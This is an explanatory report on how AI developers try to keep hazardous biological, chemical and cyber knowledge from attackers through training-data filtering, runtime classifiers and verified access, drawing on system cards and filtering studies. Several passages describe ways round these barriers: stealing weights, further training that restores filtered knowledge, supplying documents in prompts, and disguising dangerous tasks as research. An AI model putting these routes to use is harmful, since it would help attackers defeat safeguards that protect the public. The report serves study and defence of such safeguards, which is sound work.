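# Where to block hazardous knowledge in AI systems: model weights, classifiers or verified access

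## Background: three places to put a barrier

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions across most of science and engineering. A small part of what they can explain is hazardous knowledge, which is information or know-how that would materially help someone cause mass harm, chiefly with biological or chemical weapons and to a lesser degree through cyberattack. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves legitimate research as well as harm. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may ask a chatbot the same question, so the content of a question alone does not show its purpose.

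A developer that wants to answer researchers but not attackers can put a barrier in three places. It can keep hazardous knowledge out of the model, check requests and answers while the model runs, or reserve certain answers for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. How the model acquires its knowledge and how people access the model determine which barriers the developer can use and how long they last.

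### How a model acquires knowledge, and how people reach it

A language model consists of its weights, a very large collection of numbers, and a comparatively simple program that uses them to predict text. The weights start out random. During training, the program predicts the next word of a passage, compares its prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely. Repeating this over trillions of words spreads whatever helps with prediction across the weights, including the facts of virology and the usual order of steps in a laboratory procedure. Developers don't enter these facts by hand, and they can't find and delete a single one the way they could delete a page from a file.

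What the model learns therefore depends on the text the developer chooses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a mixture of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, which the company cleaned by removing duplicates and automatically sorting documents. A later stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant and teaches it to decline some requests.

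Most people use the strongest models as a hosted service. The weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and those computers receive each request and return the answer, so the developer can inspect both. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and alter them, and the developer cannot see what they do.

A model can also use knowledge that it never learned in training. If a user attaches a scientific paper, or the system runs a web search, the text becomes part of the request, and the model can summarise or apply it without any change to the weights. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, covers an early product that can do this, along with multi-step research, operating a web browser and reading files from services such as Google Drive. Retrieval limits what a developer can achieve by removing knowledge from the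 weights, because a user may be able to supply the missing document. How much the model can then help depends on how much knowledge of the surrounding science it retains.

### One request through a hosted system

A postdoctoral virologist might ask a hosted chatbot why a standard method for measuring how much virus a sample contains keeps giving inconsistent results. The question is routine in laboratory work, but it is also dual-use. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions for measuring what models refuse, classes detailed help with quantifying pathogens as something a model should refuse to the general public but give to verified researchers.

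The earliest barrier is in the model's weights and is in place before the virologist types anything. In training-data filtering, the developer removes documents on hazardous subjects before training so that the model never learns what they contain. If the filter removed papers on the method the virologist asks about, the model's answer will be vague or wrong, whoever asks. Two other techniques also act on the weights. Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge the model already has. A removable module is a part of the weights that the developer can later delete or withhold, along with the chosen knowledge confined to it during training.

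If the knowledge is in the weights, a classifier may still block the request or the answer. A classifier is a smaller automated system that checks requests or answers while the model runs. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has classifiers for biology and chemistry. Mythos 5, which is for vetted users, has the same weights without these safeguards. When a classifier flags a question in Anthropic's own apps, the system notifies the user and falls back to an older, less capable model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch. For companies that build their own software on Fable, the system by default blocks the request and returns a category of reason, but they can turn on the fallback.

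Post-training can also teach the model itself to refuse. Such a refusal comes from the weights but doesn't remove the knowledge from them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) illustrates this with tests of OpenAI's latest flagship model. An early variant without biology classifiers refused only 2.1% of requests on a benchmark about evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request, again without classifiers. A variant with no biological safeguards at all scored 69.8% on the same benchmark, which shows that OpenAI had changed the model's behaviour without removing the ability. The configurations meant for the public refused every request from the start because their classifiers blocked the task.

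The last barrier applies at the account level. Under verified access, a developer places fewer restrictions on users or organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked. The virologist's institute could apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, one of two routes to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current version of the unrestricted model. The other route is for cybersecurity teams. One condition of admission is that Anthropic, by default, keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days for monitoring, which means reviewing usage after the fact across conversations or accounts.

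### Misses and over-refusals

Every barrier lets some harmful requests through (misses) and blocks or declines some legitimate ones (over-refusals). Marshall and colleagues built their benchmark to measure both errors. Of its 542 questions, a model should answer 144 and decline the other 398 when they come from ordinary users. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the 398 and fail all 144, so neither score means much alone.

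Because attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier can block far more legitimate requests than harmful ones. A classifier that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest is very accurate by most standards. If it screened a million biology requests, 100 of them from people with harmful aims, it would miss one harmful request and block 9,999 legitimate ones. About 99 in every 100 blocked requests would be legitimate. A developer can make the classifier less sensitive to block fewer legitimate requests, but then more harmful ones pass.

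Anthropic faced this choice with Fable 5. It prioritized robustness and coverage so that it could launch sooner, and planned to improve precision later. In August 2026, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. People with everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology benefited most. Dual-use work such as virology and toxicology remained barred, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), so the virologist with the inconsistent measurements would probably have noticed little difference.

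How much a single safeguard failure matters is debatable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) argues that someone trying to make a known biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so one answer getting past one safeguard is less worrying than persistent probing. That is plausible for a novice who needs coaching, but less reassuring for a trained person who lacks one particular piece of information.

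Training filters and access checks also produce misses and over-refusals. A hazardous document that gets past a filter can lead to a miss years later, and if the filter discards a useful paper, the model lacks that knowledge for every user. Verified access produces a miss when an impostor passes the check or someone takes over an approved user's account, and an over-refusal when a genuine researcher lacks the paperwork to qualify.

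### Why developers adopted these barriers

The main developers have published safety policies that commit them to adding protections when a model reaches a given level of capability. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. These include classifiers against chemical and biological misuse and stronger security for the model's weights. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require these protections, though it had not established that it was.

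OpenAI took a similar step that summer under its own policy, the Preparedness Framework. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI executives expected upcoming models to reach the framework's high-risk class for biology. In July, the company treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, although it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of the capability.

The two policies now set roughly similar thresholds, a lower one for known weapons and an upper one for new weapons. Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's "High" class covers models that could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. A model reaches Anthropic's upper threshold, CB-2, if it can replace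 the scarce specialists that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. OpenAI's "Critical" class applies if a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or could complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention.

In late 2026, the leading models from both companies fall between these thresholds. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November, as High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Google's assessments were lower, at least for an earlier generation. Marshall and colleagues note that Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its own critical level for chemical, biological, radiological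 and nuclear risks but still applied precautionary measures.

These ratings rest mostly on written tests and exercises. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, High because it scored above the company's indicative thresholds on three of four tests. The model scored about 56% on 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, compared with about 31% for a strong human expert. On a test of repairing faulty published protocols, it scored 41%, below the expert mark of 54%. Anthropic ran an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist outperformed all three teams with a specialist, a striking result but one from a very small sample.

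Evidence from the laboratory is weaker. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology-related procedures with or without help from mid-2025 models. The trial found no statistically significant overall benefit, but so many participants in both groups failed to finish that it could have missed a real effect, and there were signs of improvement on some individual steps. Those models are also more than a year behind current ones. The developers' position is best read as precautionary, since they add barriers when they can no longer show that a model is safe without them, rather than waiting for proof that it is dangerous.

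### Who controls each barrier

Anthropic's protections for CB-1 models include real-time classifiers, controls on who may be exempt from them, and security against theft of the weights. In its general products, OpenAI relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans". Both companies mainly restrict the running model and the user's account, and leave the knowledge in the weights. This keeps the barriers adjustable. Anthropic could loosen Fable's biology classifiers two months after launch without retraining the model, and a developer that discovers a new attack can tighten its classifiers just as quickly.

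A classifier protects only the copies of a model that run behind it, so someone who obtains the weights can run the model without it. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that a highly sophisticated state attacker making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unrestricted biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights.

A barrier in the weights is included in every copy of them, but it is hard to adjust after release. A developer cannot change a setting to restore knowledge if it filtered too much, or recall copies that people have already downloaded if it filtered too little. Anyone who holds the weights can also undo the barrier by training them further on the missing material, given enough data, computing power and skill.

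Access rules are the easiest barrier to change, and the developer does not always decide the changes. Export controls made Anthropic's Mythos 5 unavailable after its release, and the company restored access for some US organisations only after the US government approved this. A laboratory that relies on verified access therefore depends on decisions that neither it nor the developer fully controls.

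| Barrier | What it acts on | When it acts | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the weights (filtering, unlearning, removable module) | What the model knows | Before release, during or after training | Anyone who holds the weights and can train them further; a user can partly get around it by supplying documents |
| Classifiers | Requests and answers | Each time someone uses the model | Whoever runs the model: the developer if it is hosted, the user if the weights are public or stolen |
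| Verified access | Accounts and organisations | At application, and for as long as access lasts | The developer, within limits that a government may set; it has no force over downloaded weights |

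## Deciding what to withhold, and from whom

Before choosing a barrier, a developer must decide which knowledge is dangerous enough to withhold and which people it wants to stop. The topic of a request is a poor guide. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. A ban on discussing toxins or growing pathogens would also stop this work, so researchers have proposed finer distinctions.

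### Three sets of biological knowledge

Marshall and colleagues divide the questions in BioTIER into three sets and recommend an access rule for each. The narrowest set, Catastrophe Avoidance, covers topics such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens, evading DNA order screening, and judging whether an engineered organism could cause a pandemic. They recommend that developers remove this material from training data and refuse it to everyone except researchers checking that the removal worked.

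Biomedical dual-use research of concern (DURC) covers work that scientists need but that has notable potential for misuse, such as general methods of virus engineering. The virologist with the inconsistent measurements would be asking about this category. Marshall and colleagues would open it to verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work. They also tag questions about "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that governments regulate most strictly, so that a developer can keep refusing to answer them, even for verified users.

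Everything in the third set, Related Biology, should be open to all. Ten of its 24 themes are intentionally close to the boundary. They include harmless or widely known information about virology, biosafety and bioweapons. These themes test whether a model refuses a subject merely because it sounds dangerous.

A developer can filter the Catastrophe Avoidance material out of a single model that serves everyone, but not dual-use research, because verified scientists need a model that still has that knowledge. The developer therefore needs another way to give scientists access while withholding the knowledge from the public.

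What to restrict is partly a matter of judgement. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the questions, and each question needed unanimous approval from its reviewers, but Marshall and colleagues still expect disputed cases and describe the threshold of risk as a gradient. Developers also disagree in practice, since only ten of the 398 restricted questions drew consistent refusals from all 52 models tested. Anthropic's classifiers for the public version of Fable block well beyond the narrowest set, including dual-use research and a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless.

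### Tiers for the data behind biological models

Like chatbots, biological AI models can hold hazardous knowledge. They learn from gene and protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to predict or design biological molecules. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that these models cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request, so safety depends mostly on controls outside them. One such control is restricting the training data.

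Early evidence suggests that this works. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) cite two models whose developers left out viral data. ESM3, which generates proteins, became noticeably worse at virus-related tasks. Evo 2, which models genomes, performed poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans. When some of these researchers trained Evo 2 further on sequences from human-infecting viruses, its predictions about them improved. The sequences evidently supplied information the model could not get from other biological data, but the improvement also shows that someone who has the excluded data can add it back through further training.

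Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose five Biosecurity Data Levels. The name echoes the biosafety levels of laboratories, but the two scales are otherwise unrelated.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biology | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
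| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range and environmental stability, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use, inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Enhancement of transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion beyond known natural strains, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Advance screening, inside a secure research environment |

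In a secure research environment, scientists bring their code to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. They could train a model there on the most hazardous data but could not export its raw weights. The restrictions would lapse for any pathogen that causes a significant outbreak, because rapid sharing matters most then.

The proposed rules would cover only newly created data, so they would do little about what chatbots have already learned from published papers. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls in general at a 2025 conference, but not these particular tiers. The scheme also rests on the assumption that a model needs data closely related to a capability to acquire it. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, models trained on lightly controlled BDL-1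 data could gain abilities that the BDL-3 controls are meant to restrict.

A parallel proposal from NTI|bio, a biosecurity group, sorts biological models themselves into four risk levels. In a 2026 commentary, *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, a University of Virginia academic doubts that university laboratories will adopt the proposal, because promotion committees reward researchers for releasing code and weights openly and give little credit for a managed release.

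### Five adversaries and the barriers they meet

A barrier that stops one attacker may not hinder another. Most of the cases that developers and biosecurity researchers discuss involve one of five kinds of attacker.

**A novice** has a basic technical education and an ordinary account, and faces every barrier on a hosted model. Fallback to another model offers less protection than it seems to, because that model may also be dangerous. Anthropic treats Opus 5, which took over as Fable's fallback, as having CB-1 capabilities, so Opus 5 needs its own classifiers. A novice may also switch to another company's more permissive model.

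**A trained expert** asks better questions and may need only one missing piece. Classifiers that look for obvious harm will probably miss this person because, as Anthropic warns, sophisticated actors know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. Classifiers that block whole dual-use fields are harder to evade, but they also block the expert's honest colleagues. Keeping knowledge out of the weights helps only if the expert cannot find a paper that contains it and attach it to the prompt.

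**A state programme** has specialists, laboratories and money. In its 2026 threat assessment, cited by Anthropic, the US intelligence community judges that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. Classifiers and account checks apply if the programme uses a hosted model, but it can also train its own model or try to steal one. It is the adversary most able to restore knowledge missing from the weights. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors, although it placed the model below its upper threshold.

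**An insider at an approved institution** has passed the access check and works with relaxed classifiers. Marshall and colleagues note that verifying identity does not verify intent, and that users may share credentials. The remaining safeguards are monitoring and withholding some knowledge even from approved users. For sensitive datasets, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest looking for unusual behaviour, such as a surge in downloads or suspicious copying in the week before someone leaves a job. They add that providers lack good records of normal activity, so false alarms are likely.

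**A thief of the weights** has to defeat the developer's security, and after that meets only the gaps in the stolen copy's knowledge.

Removing the Catastrophe Avoidance material from the weights is therefore the only measure that affects all five, provided they use that model. It is weakest against the state and the thief, who can retrain the model they hold. Classifiers and verified access work best against novices and unapproved experts, so it is important to know how much a model helps those two groups.

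### What a model adds for a novice

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the trial's senior authors for the evaluation organisation METR (2026). Nobody knew whether a beginner could turn such answers into laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in the randomised trial mentioned earlier, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

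Researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. The tasks used a harmless virus to model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Participants knew which group they were in, but the people who assessed the samples and analysed the data did not.

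Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. That difference could easily be due to chance. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend.

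Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results count against a very large effect from these models but are compatible with no effect or with a doubling.

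The participants' records suggest that the benefit was small partly because models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and beginners had little basis for spotting the errors. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading a description. People who used the models more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

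The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified the DNA assembly. But they also barred participants from studying outside the sessions or asking anyone for help, limits that a determined attacker would not accept.

Models help beginners far more with work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The one exception was a long virology exercise in which the organisers gave everyone the key scientific paper. Novices scored 0.58 without models and 0.53 with them, which the researchers considered similar. They suspect that participants who had the paper only needed to read it, not search for the information. If so, models help novices partly by finding the right literature, and withholding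 that help matters less once a novice has the document.

A large improvement in laboratory skill might not raise the danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit. That increase would still be serious, because such outbreaks include accidents and attacks that could kill very large numbers of people.

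### Stronger models in 2026

Newer models do better on written tests than the models in the trial did. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of virology questions with images, where experts average 0.22. The company also asked specialists to plan attacks with the model's help and rate its contribution from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two of the chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable colleague, while a third gave it 0. No reviewer rated it the equal of a world-leading expert.

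The reviewers complained that Mythos 5.1 offered over-optimistic plans, made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and supplied figures that turned out to be guesses. Only users who knew how to challenge the model caught these mistakes, and the rest carried them forward. The novices in Hong and colleagues' study had the same difficulty a year earlier. So expertise still seems to determine how much a user gains, and the person with the most to gain may be a competent biologist working slightly outside their own field.

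Anthropic also repeated its crop-disease exercise, this time with five teams. The specialists did slightly better than the generalists, reversing the June result, but graders could not reliably tell their work apart. With so few teams, the reversal means little. A more informative result is that seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

OpenAI considers hands-on skill and troubleshooting among the main obstacles for a novice. To test them, it collected protocols that scientists had used themselves and changed from any published version, then added errors for the model to find. GPT-6 Astra scored 48%, against 36% for a strong human expert. On four tests of the more advanced design work that might help an expert create a new threat, the model scored below the company's provisional thresholds. OpenAI says further laboratory studies could still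 change its decision to treat the model as High. Diagnosing a fault on paper is easier than fixing it in the laboratory, where most of the 2025 novices failed.

### Facts and skills

Whether a developer can remove a danger from a model's weights depends on the kind of knowledge the danger requires. Some biological hazards depend on particular findings, such as how a certain change affects a certain virus. Such effects are hard to predict from a genome because cells and organisms are so complex, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues put the strictest controls on experimental results. A model that has never seen such a finding may be unable to work it out. The finding may also appear in only a handful of papers, which the developer can leave out of the training data without affecting most users.

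Other parts of a biological attack depend on general skill. Growing cells and assembling DNA are everyday techniques in medical research, and Marshall and colleagues propose that models always answer questions about standard molecular biology, including detailed practical ones. Under their scheme, filtering can deny an attacker specific findings, but the model would still give the kind of laboratory help that seemed to benefit the trial's novices most.

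Cyberattacks depend much more on skill. An attacker has to understand how code behaves and notice where it behaves wrongly, and programmers need the same understanding to write and repair it. By reading and running code, a model can also find flaws that no document describes. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on software flaws that became public only after the model's training data ended, so no filter could have removed documents describing them. The model turned these flaws into working attacks far more often than its predecessor did, and in the process it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

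Remembered facts do play some part in a model's ability to exploit flaws. On an older public test, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded with a different flaw from 2024 that it recalled. Deleting descriptions of old flaws might therefore weaken a model slightly, but it would also deprive defenders of those descriptions, and the model's underlying ability would remain.

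Developers therefore separate cyber requests by task. Anthropic lets every user of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, which defenders must do before they can fix them, but its classifiers block riskier work. For cyberattacks, deciding what to withhold largely means deciding which actions the running model may perform, and for whom.

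## Keeping knowledge out of the weights by filtering training data

A model's training text may contain hundreds of millions of documents, and only a small fraction of them deal with hazardous biology or chemistry. No team could read every document, so a developer that wants to leave out the hazardous ones must use software to find them.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public account of such a filter. The researchers built a filter, trained models with and without it, and released the models for others to study. Most of the team work at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, or at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They presented the study in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

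### How the filter works

O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 scientific papers as examples of what the filter should remove. Experts had collected these papers for an earlier benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The papers and the benchmark's questions are called a "proxy" because they concern subjects close to bioweapons but are fairly harmless themselves, so researchers can work with them openly. The team used another 66,360 papers on general biology as examples of what to keep.

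The first screen searches every training document for technical terms that seldom appear in ordinary text. A language model picked out these terms from about 15,000 of the proxy papers, and the team dropped those that were too common in general biology, leaving 6,178. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training set.

Searching for words takes little compute, but it flags many harmless documents. In a test on a mixture of scientific papers and web pages, the search flagged 98% of the proxy documents, but more than half of everything it flagged was harmless. The list of search terms includes "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", a condition in which a baby is born with an unusually small head, so the search could easily flag a public-health page about the Zika virus.

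A document classifier then judges only the flagged documents. It is similar to the classifiers that check users' requests, but it sorts training text before the model is trained. The team trained ModernBERT, a small existing language model, to do this using 198,184 labelled documents. Hazardous material on the web may not look like a scientific paper, so another model first rewrote many of the papers among these documents as lectures, exams and articles.

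The classifier scores each passage from 0 to 1, and the team removed any document with a passage scoring above 0.0105, a very cautious threshold. That threshold removed about 5% of documents in the last and most scientific part of the training data, whereas a threshold of 0.5 removed about 2%.

Discarding documents leaves the training set smaller and less scientific. The team therefore replaced them with documents that the word search had flagged but the classifier had cleared. Many of these cover neighbouring parts of biology, so the model still trains on about as much science as it would have without the filter.

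Building and running both screens took 0.83% as much computing as training the model. About half of that was used to generate examples for training the document classifier. A developer only has to generate these examples once, so the percentage should be lower for a larger model.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Each model learned from 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. These models are small by current standards, and the team stopped training once the unfiltered one could answer about half of the WMDP biology questions.

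Those questions were a poor test, because always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The team discarded 405 questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question itself. They also used a second format, in which the model sees each answer separately and the one it assigns the highest probability counts as its choice. Guessing would score 25% in this format too.

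| Filter | Hazard questions, options shown together | Hazard questions, options scored separately | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word search alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word search, with the classifier added for the final part of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word search and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

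In the second format, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They did somewhat better than that when they could see the options together, perhaps because a model can then rule out implausible answers. The team also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were less used to exams. Extra practice on multiple-choice questions raised the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by about two points each, so the gap between them remained.

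General ability hardly changed. The apparent improvement in the third row comes almost entirely from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, and is weak evidence that filtering makes a model better. The tests cover biology only at high-school and college level, so they cannot show whether a working virologist would find the filtered model less useful.

### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues simulated an attacker who has downloaded the weights by training their models further on the WMDP papers, for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted the attack throughout, whereas safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

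The study compared filtering with one such safeguard, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing when a hazardous subject comes up. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even when the further training used Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The filtered models' hazard scores did not change in that test, probably because filtering leaves little hazardous knowledge to recover, while circuit breaking only suppresses knowledge that is still in the weights.

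O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many. An attacker who can run 100 steps can run thousands more for little extra money. They suspect that collecting good training text would be harder.

How much further training a filter can withstand also depends on how researchers measure recovery. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They measured how much medical text a filtered model needed to train on before it could predict new medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. Their largest model needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly 1/3,000 of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*.

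The two results are compatible. A model can probably learn to predict medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, well before it can answer questions about their findings. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the training settings that undid each filter fastest. Still, 300 million tokens is not a general measure of a filter's strength.

Glarou and Jaggi found that a developer can make filtered knowledge harder to restore by using some of the discarded medical documents. Every 50 training steps, they adjusted the weights to make this text less likely, the reverse of ordinary training. Restoring the knowledge then took about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and the model's performance on general text barely declined. In their smallest model, restoring it took only three times as many tokens as with filtering alone.

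A user who has the right document can get around filtering by putting it in the prompt, without training the model further. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, designed to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But every defence in the study failed when the team trained the model further and then supplied the abstract.

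### Anthropic's published experiment

Anthropic ran a similar experiment covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of recognising harmful documents. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, to judge each document was the most accurate, but it was too expensive for a whole training set. They instead used a much smaller model trained for the task, which was nearly as accurate.

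Chen and colleagues also had Sonnet double-check what the small model flagged, which should have made the filter more precise. But the model trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on hazard questions than one trained with no filter. They suspect that the artificial documents they had used to compare classifiers did not resemble real training text. A classifier's test accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to what a model will learn from the text the classifier lets through.

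With the best filter, the score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. The filters in the second and third rows of the table above removed 42% and 50% of the advantage over chance when the answer options appeared together, and nearly all of it when they did not. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in chemistry, biology, prose or code. They did not test whether further training or a document in the prompt would restore the lost ability.

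In both studies, even the unfiltered models had little knowledge of the subject. By comparison, an ordinary open-weight model with 14 billion parameters answers 79% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. Removing a third of a small advantage is weak evidence of how a filter would affect a model that has learned the subject well.

### Removing words instead of documents

Many documents are only partly about a sensitive subject. One text in a widely used training set describes growing vegetables indoors and mentions in passing that this avoids food poisoning. A document filter has to keep or discard all of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove only the relevant words.

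They also used medicine as the stand-in and tried to preserve biology. Their classifier scores every token in its context, because "virus" has different meanings in medicine and computer security. In one version of the filter, the model processes the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. The other version replaces them with a blank marker.

For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens left the model better at biology than removing whole documents did. Removing tokens could also eliminate far more medical ability. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with medical tokens blanked out predicted medical text as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. The filtered models did little better than chance on medical exam questions. One reply was circular, saying that a red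 eye can result from factors "such as a red eye".

Both kinds of filter had a greater effect on larger models, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. This is encouraging, but the leading models are far larger, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise treats it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text that has passed a filter. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies the effect of size in models of proteins.

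When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. A developer can compensate by removing more of the doubtful text, but this somewhat reduces the model's performance on everything. A large enough model will relearn most of the harmless material lost this way from the text that remains.

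### Whether an ignorant model can refuse well

A model trained on filtered data may answer a hazardous question confidently but incorrectly. Developers would rather it declined, and researchers disagree about whether lacking the knowledge makes declining easier.

Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained with blanks refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

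Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that a model needs hazardous knowledge to refuse precisely. They put a special marker before hazardous sentences in the training text, then taught the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse when it was absent. The public version runs without the marker. In a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy on WMDP biology questions fell from 79% to 18%, while the score on a set of general and biological questions fell only from 80% to 74%. Ordinary refusal training cut that second score to 48%. When they varied the amount of hazardous knowledge in the model, versions with more of it tended to refuse more selectively, although the correlation was moderate.

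These findings concern different boundaries. Rathi and Radford had their models separate medicine from everything else, which a model can do by recognising that a subject is unfamiliar. Their filtered models were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another. Lee and colleagues wanted a model to refuse hazardous biology while still answering questions about ordinary virology, which is much closer to the dual-use problem. Filtering may therefore help a model refuse a whole field but make it worse at distinguishing between topics within that field. The marker method leaves all the knowledge in the weights, so it protects only a model whose weights stay private.

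### The dispute between Wei and O'Brien

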